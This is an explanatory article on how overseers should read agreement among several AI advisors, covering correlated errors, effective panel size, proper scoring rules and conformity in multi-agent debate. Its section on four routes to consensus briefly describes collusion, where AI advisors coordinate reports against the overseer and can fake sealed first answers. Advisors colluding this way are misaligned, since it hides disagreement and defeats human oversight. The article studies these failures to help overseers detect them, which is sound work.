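# Keeping disagreement visible among several AI advisors

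## What does an overseer lose when several AI advisors give one answer?

People can put one question to several AI models and compare the answers to guard against the mistakes of any single model. Doctors, courts and forecasters have long used panels of people for the same purpose, and software companies now sell the AI version. Microsoft offers a mode called Model Council, which runs a research question through a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time, keeps both reports whole, and adds a summary of where they agree and diverge. GitHub has added a reviewer to its coding assistant from a different model family than the model doing the work. A panel like this gives its user a conclusion and a pattern of agreement or disagreement that is easy to misread.

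A company wants to release a new version of its payment software and asks three models whether the release is safe. All three answer yes. The company is the *overseer*, the person or institution that consults the models and must decide what to do. Each model is an *advisor*. An advisor's *private judgment* is the answer it would give alone, without seeing or anticipating the others' answers. Its *report* is the answer it actually gives the overseer, which can differ from its private judgment. The term "private judgment" refers only to what a model would answer under those conditions, so using it doesn't require a view about the model's inner life.

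This case is close to current practice. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), one model wrote software patches and three reviewer models from different makers (DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral) each estimated the probability that a patch would fail its tests. The reviewers saw the problem description, the full change and forty lines of code around each changed region, but could not run any code. Because they all saw the same material, all three will miss a fault that lies outside it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) proposes requiring several independent AI agents to reach consensus before anyone signs off on a change. Under that rule, unanimity triggers the release, so it matters a good deal how reliably unanimity indicates that a change is sound.

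### Why an overseer wants to see the spread

The economics of forecasting describes what is lost fairly precisely. *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) considers three experts who privately put the probability of rain at 40%, 50% and 90%, but agree to report 60% each. We can replace rain with the failure of the software release.

An overseer who sees estimates of 40%, 50% and 90% knows that the advisors disagree, and can consult a fourth advisor or ask the third what it found. Three reports of 60% would not prompt either step. This is the first of four reasons that Neyman and Roughgarden offer for wanting to see disagreement. The second is that the overseer can use what it has learned about how far to trust each advisor. If it trusts the third advisor twice as much as either of the others, weighting their private estimates gives 67.5%.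 Applying the same weights to three identical reports still gives 60%, so that knowledge has no effect. Third, the overseer wants to find out which advisor deserves more trust. If the release fails, the advisor at 90% was much more accurate than the one at 40%, but if all three reported 60%, they get the same credit.

The fourth and most damaging reason is that the overseer cannot work out from the reports what any advisor thought. The shared figure need not be the average of the private ones, so the overseer may lose the average as well as the spread. Under a standard payment rule, any shared report between 54.6% and 63.7% would have earned these three experts more in total than honest reports, whatever the outcome. They could also have agreed on reports that differ from one another.

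Freeman, Pennock and colleagues also wrote in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) that an overseer who sees no spread among the forecasts may put too much confidence in the pooled forecast.

People are more likely to abandon a correct answer when their AI advisors unanimously disagree with it. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 participants advice from panels of simple AI predictors, each right on 70% of the cases. In some tests, the participant's first answer was correct but the majority of a three-predictor panel was wrong. Participants guessing people's incomes kept their correct answer 60% of the time when one predictor dissented, but only 21% of the time when the panel was unanimous. The drops were similar for predictions of reoffending and dating choices.

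That is some evidence that visible dissent protects an overseer's own judgment, but the overseer has to know how to interpret it. The same participants also switched to a *correct* majority less often when a predictor dissented (46% against 90% in the income task). In cases where they had first disagreed with the panel, their accuracy hardly differed, at 51% with a dissenter and 57% without. When panels of five split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy.

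### How much three yes answers are worth

Suppose the company starts with even odds that the release is safe, and each advisor is right 80% of the time, whether the release is safe or not. An advisor then says yes to a safe release with probability 0.8 and to an unsafe one with probability 0.2. Because a yes is four times as likely when the release is safe, by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of safety by four, and a no divides them by four.

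If the three advisors err independently, three yes answers give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of 64/65, about 98.5%. If the second and third advisors are copies of the first and always answer as it does, their answers add no evidence, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability is 80%. An independent panel that splits two to one in favour of release also gives 80%, because the odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 4 to 1. A company that sees this split therefore knows as much about the release as a company that sees three copies agree, but the company with the copies is likely to believe the probability is 98.5%.

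Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general form. A unanimous panel of K independent advisors, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p, is correct with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^K). A panel that is all wrong looks the same as one that is all right, and is rare only if the advisors are independent, as the formula assumes. When the panel splits, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin. Fourteen advisors who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 93.8% of the time, but if the overseer sees them divide eight to six, the majority is right with probability 84.5%, the same as for two advisors who agree with no one dissenting.

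Sasahara and colleagues also argue that good independent advisors should often disagree. If three independent advisors are each right 80% of the time, they are all right on 51.2% of questions, all wrong on 0.8%, and split on the other 48%. With twenty independent advisors who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent from the rest on about 61% of questions, even though the majority is almost never wrong. So if a company has put a hundred hard questions to its panel and never seen a split, its advisors may not be independent. The paper calls this shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit". It is evidence of dependence only after allowing for easy questions and advisors of unequal skill, either of which also makes splits rarer, and it gives no information about any single question.

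Real panels fall somewhere between full independence and three copies, and even slight dependence can greatly weaken the evidence from a unanimous answer. If the three advisors have a 1% chance of a common failure that makes them all say yes regardless, such as a misleading test summary they all read, the probability of three yes answers is 0.99 × 0.512 + 0.01 ≈ 0.517 when the release is safe and 0.99 × 0.008 + 0.01 ≈ 0.018 when it is not. The odds fall from 64 to 1 to about 29 to 1. Adding advisors doesn't fix this. Ten unanimous advisors would give odds of over a million to one if they were independent, but with the 1% chance of common failure they give less than 12 to 1, which is weaker evidence than three gave. Ten advisors all approve a safe release by their own judgment only about 11% of the time, while the common failure produces ten yes answers 1% of the time whether or not the release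 is safe, and each further advisor brings the first figure closer to the second.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out this effect for police line-ups. With a 1% chance that the line-up is biased against the suspect, and even odds of guilt beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses brings the probability of guilt to 95%. They also cite an old legal rule with the same logic, under which the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judea, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges found guilty. The line-up result depends on the hidden failure being all or nothing and pushing every witness the same way. If a milder failure left the witnesses some ability to tell guilt from innocence, confidence would rise again once enough of them had testified.

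The 80% example assumes that a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally common, which needs correcting before anyone applies it to code. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models as reviewers of hardware designs, and they rejected correct modules 325 times but missed bugs only 59 times. A yes from reviewers like these is therefore stronger evidence than a no. Suppose, for illustration, that an advisor approves 80% of safe releases and 5% of unsafe ones. A yes then multiplies the odds that a release is safe by 16, while a no divides them by less than 5, so a two-to-one vote for release from an independent panel multiplies the odds by about 54. Because the same vote from two panels can justify different decisions, an overseer has one more reason to keep the individual answers and a history of who gave them.

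### Four routes to the same consensus

The company with its three yes answers can't tell from the answers alone how they came about. There are four main possibilities.

| Route | Private judgments (example) | Reports | Is there a hidden disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real agreement | safe, safe, safe; the release is safe | safe, safe, safe | No |
| Correlated error | safe, safe, safe; the release is unsafe | safe, safe, safe | No |
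| Conformity | safe, safe, unsafe | safe, safe, safe | Yes |
| Collusion | safe, unsafe, unsafe | safe, safe, safe | Usually |

*Real agreement* is the case the overseer hopes for, in which the advisors examined the release separately and reached the same correct answer. Their consensus should then count for something like the full 64 to 1. This does happen, and it can be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses agreement among independently trained models to check answers, and its analysis identifies how much the models' errors differ as the decisive factor.

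*Correlated error* is the tendency of different models to be wrong on the same questions, often in the same way. Models from different companies can still share these errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that three leading models from three providers together gave about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In this case each advisor already reports its private judgment, so better incentives for honesty or stricter separation between advisors will only produce the same wrong answer.

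*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that on three sets of medical questions, between 13% and 22% of the answers on which all eight candidates agreed were wrong. On a much harder set, the figure was 79%. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Adding retrieved documents that contradicted the answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Most of the errors remained, but only the new evidence changed any answers. An overseer who suspects correlated error should therefore look for a test, a document or a different kind of advisor.

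An advisor shows *conformity* when it moves its reported answer towards its peers' answer for reasons other than better evidence. If the third advisor would have said "unsafe" alone but says "safe" after reading the other two, the discussion has hidden a disagreement from the overseer. The overseer can often recover it by keeping a *sealed first answer*, recorded before the advisor sees anything from the others. Failing that, it can run a fresh copy of the model that has never seen the discussion, which the chair of a human committee cannot do. An advisor that withdraws an objection because a colleague showed that the supposed bug was harmless is not conforming, and the overseer would be wrong to treat its first answer as the truer one.

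In *collusion*, several advisors coordinate their reports against the overseer's purpose, with or without exchanging messages. Their reports hide their private judgments, just as the three reports of 60 hid judgments of 40, 50 and 90. The hidden judgments may also agree with one another. If three advisors that would each say "unsafe" alone all report "safe", the overseer loses a unanimous warning. Collusion is the hardest of the four routes to undo, because advisors that have settled on an answer in advance can also put it in the sealed envelope.

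These causes of agreement can also combine. Two advisors may share an error and a third may defer to them, so all three give the same wrong answer. Distinguishing the causes still helps the overseer see which remedies could work. Recovering the advisors' private judgments helps against conformity and collusion, but not against correlated error, because the private judgments contain the same error.

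### Paying one forecaster for the truth

This all assumes that an advisor working alone would report its private judgment. Economists have a standard way to give it a reason to, called a *scoring rule*, which pays a forecaster according to its forecast and what then happens. The rule is *proper* if no report gives a lone forecaster a higher expected payment than the probability it actually believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower one. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because the forecaster receives the same payment whatever it reports.

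The best-known strictly proper scoring rule is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. In Freeman and colleagues' version, a forecaster that reports probability p scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it does not. For an AI advisor, the score may serve as a training reward, or the overseer may use it to decide whether to keep consulting the advisor.

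Suppose the advisor's true probability that the release will fail is b. If it reports p, its expected payment is

E(p) = b[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − b)[1 − p²].

Differentiating with respect to p gives

E′(p) = 2b(1 − p) − 2(1 − b)p = 2(b − p).

The slope of E(p) is positive when p is below b, zero at p = b and negative above it, so the expected payment is highest only when the advisor reports what it believes. Since E(b) − E(p) = (b − p)², a misreport lowers the expected payment by the square of the gap between report and belief. An advisor that believes 0.6 and reports 0.6 earns 0.84 if the release fails and 0.64 if it doesn't, an average of 0.76 given its belief. If it reports 0.9 instead, it earns 0.99 or 0.19, an average of 0.67, which is lower by 0.3² = 0.09.

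The squares do real work here. A simpler scheme would pay the advisor whatever probability it had put on the actual outcome, p if the release fails and 1 − p if it does not. The expected payment is then bp + (1 − b)(1 − p), whose slope in p is the constant 2b − 1. An advisor that believes 0.6 would do best to report certainty, and the overseer would receive a panel of overconfident extremes. (Neyman and Roughgarden write the quadratic rule with an extra factor of two, as 1 − 2(1 − p)², which changes the scale of the payments and none of the incentives.)

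The derivation assumes that an advisor cares only about its own payment, and it fails when several advisors can pool their rewards and misreport together. It also doesn't show that the advisor's belief b is accurate. If an advisor gives a 10% chance of failure to a release that is going to fail, it maximises its expected payment by reporting 10%. If two other advisors make the same error, they will honestly report 10% too.

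## When does agreement among models reflect a shared mistake?

The company can't tell from a single unanimous answer whether its advisors share an error. But it can go back to questions whose answers it has since learned and check how often its advisors were wrong together.

### Measuring error without counting shared success

Raw agreement is a poor guide to shared mistakes, because good models agree whenever they are both right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. If each is right half the time, they agree on only 50%.

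Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong options at random would match a third of the time. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs matched 60% of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they matched 42.3% of the time, against 12.7% by chance. The researchers also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job. Where human ratings were available for comparison, the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies correlated at about 0.65.

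The chance figures assume that a model that answers wrongly is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. If one wrong option misleads most readers, two models with nothing in common will often both choose it, so shared training may not explain the whole gap between 33% and 60%. The measure also fails on yes-or-no questions like the company's, because two wrong models always give the same answer.

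Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, and m the number of options. Two unrelated models would then agree with probability

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the average probability that answers drawn from the two models would match. The similarity score is

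κp = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Suppose two models give the same answer on 85% of four-option questions, each with full confidence. If each is right 80% of the time, chance agreement is 65.3% and κp is 0.57. If each is right 90% of the time, chance agreement is 81.3% and κp is only 0.20. (This formula also treats all wrong options as equally tempting.)

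### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues scored 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three of their datasets. In the two datasets drawn from leaderboards, models from the same developer also made more similar errors, but the link with accuracy remained even after the researchers accounted for who made the models.

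Goel and colleagues found that the similarity of models' mistakes barely changed with question difficulty, rising slightly on the hardest questions. They were testing whether strong models make similar mistakes because they have only the hardest questions left to miss. The trend was steeper among models with extra training in following instructions, possibly because developers use similar examples for that training. In one small comparison, models with different internal designs made less similar mistakes, but only if they had this training. Two instruction-trained models of the usual transformer design, from different developers, had a similarity score of 0.16 to 0.17, while a transformer and a model of another design from the same developer scored 0.11. Without the training, the two transformers scored 0.02 to 0.04 and the mixed pair scored 0.06. Goel and colleagues conclude that a new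 design may not be enough to make models differ.

So the models a company would most like to have on its panel may also be the least independent of one another.

### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A formula from survey statistics turns correlation into an effective number of opinions. Suppose n advisors make errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

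Var(average) = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

The average of k independent advisors would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives

k = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0, all n opinions count in full, and if ρ is 1, they count as one. k never exceeds 1/ρ, however many advisors the company adds.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers had probably leaked into training. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, or 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), and averaging them removes only about 15% of the error variance.

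Spiro defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so 77% of the error is not necessarily a shared flaw. If two forecasters both know that an event has a 30% chance, and each adds a small independent slip with a standard deviation of 0.1, the outcome contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to both errors and each slip adds 0.01. Their errors then correlate at 0.21/0.22, or 0.95. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these questions. The models still had room to improve, since the site's human crowd had an average squared error of 0.084, against 0.161 for the best model.

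*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) avoids the random outcome by using fixed questions. Nine models from seven families judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The judges' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation, making the nine equivalent to only 1.94.

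Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings that the models share and most people don't. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but this comparison favours people because their votes come from the same pool of labels that defines the right answer.

The formula assumes equal variances, equal correlations and a simple average. Kohli tested the equal-correlation assumption with a second method that doesn't need it, and got 2.16. The formula also doesn't account for any bias that all the advisors share. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and adding more models with the same bias would not remove it from the average.

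More seriously, an overseer can't tell from the effective number how far to trust a unanimous answer. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of a set of yes-or-no questions. In one version, all three are right on a quarter of the questions, and a different pair is wrong on each remaining quarter. In another, all three are wrong on a quarter, and a different single model is wrong on each remaining quarter. The errors of any two models are uncorrelated in both versions, so the formula gives an effective number of three. Yet a unanimous answer is always right in the first version and always wrong in the second.

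The example is artificial, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves in general that, for three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them are wrong. Chen measured that rate directly for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems, or 5.2%. That is about two and a half times the rate a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations, though an estimate based on 17 cases is rough.

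A vote, or any other rule that picks one of the models' answers, fails on questions that all the models miss, so no such rule could score above 94.8% on those mathematics problems. But models that all fail on an open-ended problem can give different wrong answers, and the overseer would then see a disagreement. Chen's rate of shared failure is therefore an upper limit on how often the models agree on a wrong answer.

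Answer format also affects how often models all miss the same question. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model missed. When the models had to answer 79 such questions without seeing the options, there were 10 that every model missed. With dozens of models and a short list of options, at least one model usually picks the right answer. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often a whole panel will fail together on open questions.

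### Majority voting against the best single model

A majority vote among models is often less accurate than the best single model, though it would be much more accurate than its members if their errors were independent. The table shows Kohli's four tests alongside a benchmark of 305 multiple-choice questions from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026).

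| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |

The last figure for Colombian law, about 98%, is the calculated accuracy of fifteen independent voters who are each right 74.6% of the time, the average for these models. The real models fell well short because they tended to make the same mistakes. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

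At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote is wrong.

The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, and it beat the average model by almost ten points. An overseer that doesn't know which model is best can therefore gain a good deal from voting, while one with a reliable record of the models' past performance may do better to follow the strongest. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible panel of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The majority vote beat the panel's best member in 9.95% of panels on one benchmark, 4.68% on another and 0.61% on a third. This test is strict because it picks the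 best member with hindsight.

Part of the problem is that weaker models can outvote a stronger one, so Chen also compared models of similar accuracy. Combining three different models beat combining three answers from the single best model by 2.7 percentage points on average. Diversity seems to help when it doesn't require the overseer to accept weaker advisors.

Disagreement within a panel can warn of likely errors even when the panel's majority is less accurate than its best member. In Kohli's main test, where the nine judges were worth two independent votes, the majority was right on 90.9% of the 319 items where all nine agreed, but on only 63.1% of the items where they split. No disagreement warned of the errors on the other 29 unanimous items. All nine judges gave the same wrong answer on these items, which made up 9.1% of the unanimous ones, whereas independent judges would have done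 so on about 0.02%.

### What can expose an error that every advisor shares

Neither honest payment nor sealed first answers can expose a shared error, because the advisors' reports already match their private judgments.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a formal version of this limit in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Suppose two models both accept a claim and reject its opposite, and exactly one of the two statements is true. Swapping which statement is true changes none of the verdicts, so no calculation on the verdicts alone can separate a shared mistake from a shared insight. Rewards can still help before the advisors give their verdicts, if they lead an advisor to run a test it would have skipped, or if training on real outcomes changes what it believes.

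Buying models from different companies, the obvious way to get different training, reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models, reading their verdicts from their internal activity. With one of two reading methods, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that rate rose slightly.

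Their formula shows why. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

Two reviewers that each approve 20% of faulty releases, with an error correlation of ρ = 0.36, will both approve 4% + 5.8% = 9.8% of them. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each reviewer's error rate instead reduces it to 4.2%. Mixing model families may still be worthwhile because it could also make coordination harder.

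A more targeted choice of models may do better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts using a compression program, which shrinks two texts further when they share patterns. Among 38 models, pairs whose replies shared fewer patterns also shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose replies differed more in meaning did not. Panels of five models chosen by the compression method produced about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than panels of similar accuracy, and slightly more right ones. In some cases the panel probably reached no majority instead of a wrong one, which is better for an overseer than a confident mistake.

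Newer models may change these figures, because the 2025 leaderboard studies and Spiro's forecasts cover models that are now old, and accuracy has risen since. Suppose each reviewer now approves only 5% of faulty releases, but ρ has risen to 0.6. By the same formula, both would approve about 3.1% of them, down from the 9.8% above, but the second reviewer would catch only 38% of the first one's misses, down from 51%. Better models can therefore make joint failures rarer while making a second reviewer less likely to catch what the first one misses. It is not known whether ρ has risen that far. Manrique and colleagues found that their strongest models gave similar answers regardless of who made them, but they measured raw agreement, which rises with accuracy anyway.

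Giving models **different evidence** can help when their training lacks the needed information. Some of the hardest Colombian questions were about a resolution that nobody had shown the models, and one was about a court ruling probably too recent for their training data. Adding fifteen more models with the same gap would not have helped, but providing the missing document might have. For the software release, that could mean giving one advisor the production logs and another the full code.

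**Outside checks** don't depend on the advisors' judgment. The company can run the software on a small share of payments before releasing it to everyone. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* recommends human review and rule-based checks alongside AI judges with different training histories.

An overseer who doesn't know the right answer can still catch some shared errors by asking about a claim and its opposite separately. If two advisors both accept "the release is safe" and both accept "the release is unsafe", they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' ordinary answers, depending on the dataset. In the remaining cases, the models were wrong but consistent, so the check could not distinguish their answers from agreement on the truth.

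To learn how common shared mistakes are, the company has to compare the models' answers in many past cases with what happened. Chen's 130 science questions produced no joint failures, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

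## Why do models that discuss a question end up agreeing?

The models in those tests of shared error answered separately. Many systems instead let the models read one another's answers before a vote, so that one might catch another's mistake. The models usually end up agreeing, sometimes because one corrected the others and sometimes because a minority gave in to the majority.

### How a multi-agent debate works

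Researchers call the usual procedure *multi-agent debate*. If the company used it to decide on its software release, it would go like this:

1. Each advisor answers alone and gives its reasons.
2. Each advisor then receives the others' answers and reasons, along with its own earlier answer, and decides whether to keep or revise it.
3. The advisors repeat the second step for one or more further rounds, each time reading the messages from the round before.
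4. The system takes a vote and reports the most common answer.

"Debate" can also mean a contest in which models argue for competing answers before a judge. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) distinguishes this from multi-agent debate. In a contest, the judge uses the arguments to assess an answer it may be unable to produce or check itself, and the debaters don't need to agree. In multi-agent debate, the advisors that argue also vote, so an argument that misleads one of them directly changes the result.

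Models often change their answers when asked the same question twice, so comparing the vote before and after a debate doesn't isolate the effect of the discussion. To measure that effect, researchers compare debate with *isolated self-correction*, in which a model gets its own earlier answer and the same request to revise it, but sees nothing from its peers.

### Ten copies of one model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of the same small model debate for three rounds. They tested three models this way, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's output). The copies answered maths problems with awkwardly large numbers (GSM-Hard) and multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard). In the second and third rounds, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence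 and shortened reasoning. The researchers compared debate with self-correction and with a control in which the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to check whether merely reading more text changed the answers.

| Test | Model | One copy, one answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
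| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate often beat a single answer, but it scored below self-correction in all six comparisons, though the two Llama differences could be chance. In five of the six, the copies did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading their peers' work on the same problem. Debate also used two to three and a half times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as self-correction. Most of the extra tokens came from reading other copies' messages.

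On MMLU-Hard, the Qwen copies gave their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as copies abandoning their own reasoning, but the measure also counts copies that had held that answer all along. In the first round, before any contact, an average of 87.2% of the copies in a team already gave the same answer. The comparison with self-correction is better evidence that discussion produces agreement. Qwen's final agreement on MMLU-Hard was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction, and Llama's on the maths problems was 67.6% and 46.5%.

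The other figure, 32.3 percentage points, measures how often a correct answer lost the vote. At least one Ministral copy had the right answer at the end of the debate on 53.0% of the maths problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Conformity explains this poorly, since only 26.5% of these copies matched their peers' most common answer, and they agreed with each other less after debate than after self-correction. By the last round, a copy with the right answer dropped it 70% of the time. Ministral also did much worse when it read unrelated reasoning than when it self-corrected, so long messages of any kind seem to lower its accuracy.

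A large gap doesn't necessarily mean failure. On MMLU-Hard, the gap was larger after self-correction than after debate for all three models. Ten copies that still disagree are more likely to include a right answer, if only by chance.

Luck matters much less on the maths problems because the copies had to produce a number, and debate did lose correct answers on these problems. At least one Ministral copy was right on 57% of the problems in the first round. That share fell to 53% after debate and rose to 67% after self-correction. In 100 cases the Ministral team reached the right answer by self-correction but not by debate, and in 56 of those most of the copies had been right before the debate.

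### The first majority usually wins

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, followed smaller groups for longer. They tested three open models of 8 to 10 billion parameters on questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety, with three copies of the same model in each group. Among groups that disagreed at first, 94% to 99% were unanimous by the twelfth round of debate, compared with about 36% in a control where the copies reflected alone for the same number of rounds.

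The copies usually agreed on the answer that most of them had given at the start. In three-round debates that began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimously, the final answer matched the initial majority in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. This helps accuracy when the majority is right. When the initial majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups ended up unanimous on that wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% after reflection alone.

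Debate improved on the initial vote by about one percentage point in two of the models and by half a point in the third, where the gain was uncertain. But unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after reflection, at 9.8% of questions compared with 6.6% for Qwen, and 19.2% compared with 11.8% for Llama. By the formula for the effective number of opinions, three copies that had debated an initially contested question for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent advisors, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. These low figures follow almost directly from the unanimity, since copies that always give the same answer are always right or wrong together.

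An advisor that joins the majority is not necessarily reasoning badly. Suppose that the company's three advisors are independent and each right 80% of the time, and that the third answers "unsafe" and then learns that the other two answered "safe". A two-to-one split still makes the odds 4 to 1 that the release is safe, so the third advisor should change its answer. If the company then treats the three yes answers as independent, it will put the odds at 64 to 1, sixteen times too high, although every advisor has drawn a sensible conclusion. It can avoid the mistake by counting the answers from before the discussion, which is one use of a sealed first answer. (The switch is harder to justify among copies of one model, whose answers add less to one another.)

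The written explanations don't reliably show why an advisor changed its answer. Batra and colleagues took cases in which a copy had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning it had written, and made it answer immediately after reading its peers. Depending on the model, the copy had already changed its answer in 49% to 65% of these cases, compared with 13% to 35% for changes made during solitary reflection. Many of the explanations therefore came after the choice they appeared to support. The peers' arguments still had an effect. For Qwen, reading a peer's reasoning without its answer moved the choice about twice as far as reading the answer alone.

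### Telling persuasion from yielding

An advisor can change its answer because it reconsidered, because it saw that others disagreed, or because it read a convincing argument. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these causes. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, first answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions alone. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 answers to follow. Each copy then answered again in three separate runs, all starting from the same first answer. In one run it saw nothing from its peers, in another only their answers, and in the third their answers and reasoning.

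Hao and colleagues counted a changed answer as reconsideration if the copy had seen nothing from its peers. This happened in 37% of cases. Of the copies that kept their answer in that run, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer when they saw only their peers' answers, which the researchers call "strict conformity". Others switched to a peer's answer only when they also saw the reasoning.

| What the copy saw when it changed | Changes | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
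|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The changes in the last row come closest to persuasion, but they were no more likely to correct a mistake than to introduce one. Advisors can also be persuaded by bad arguments. In a further test on questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them, it accepted a single peer's wrong answer 64% of the time when the answer came without an explanation, 78% when the peer added general text that did nothing to solve the problem, and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a newer model, accepted the wrong answer 20% of the time without an explanation, 12% with the general text, and 37% with the plausible argument.

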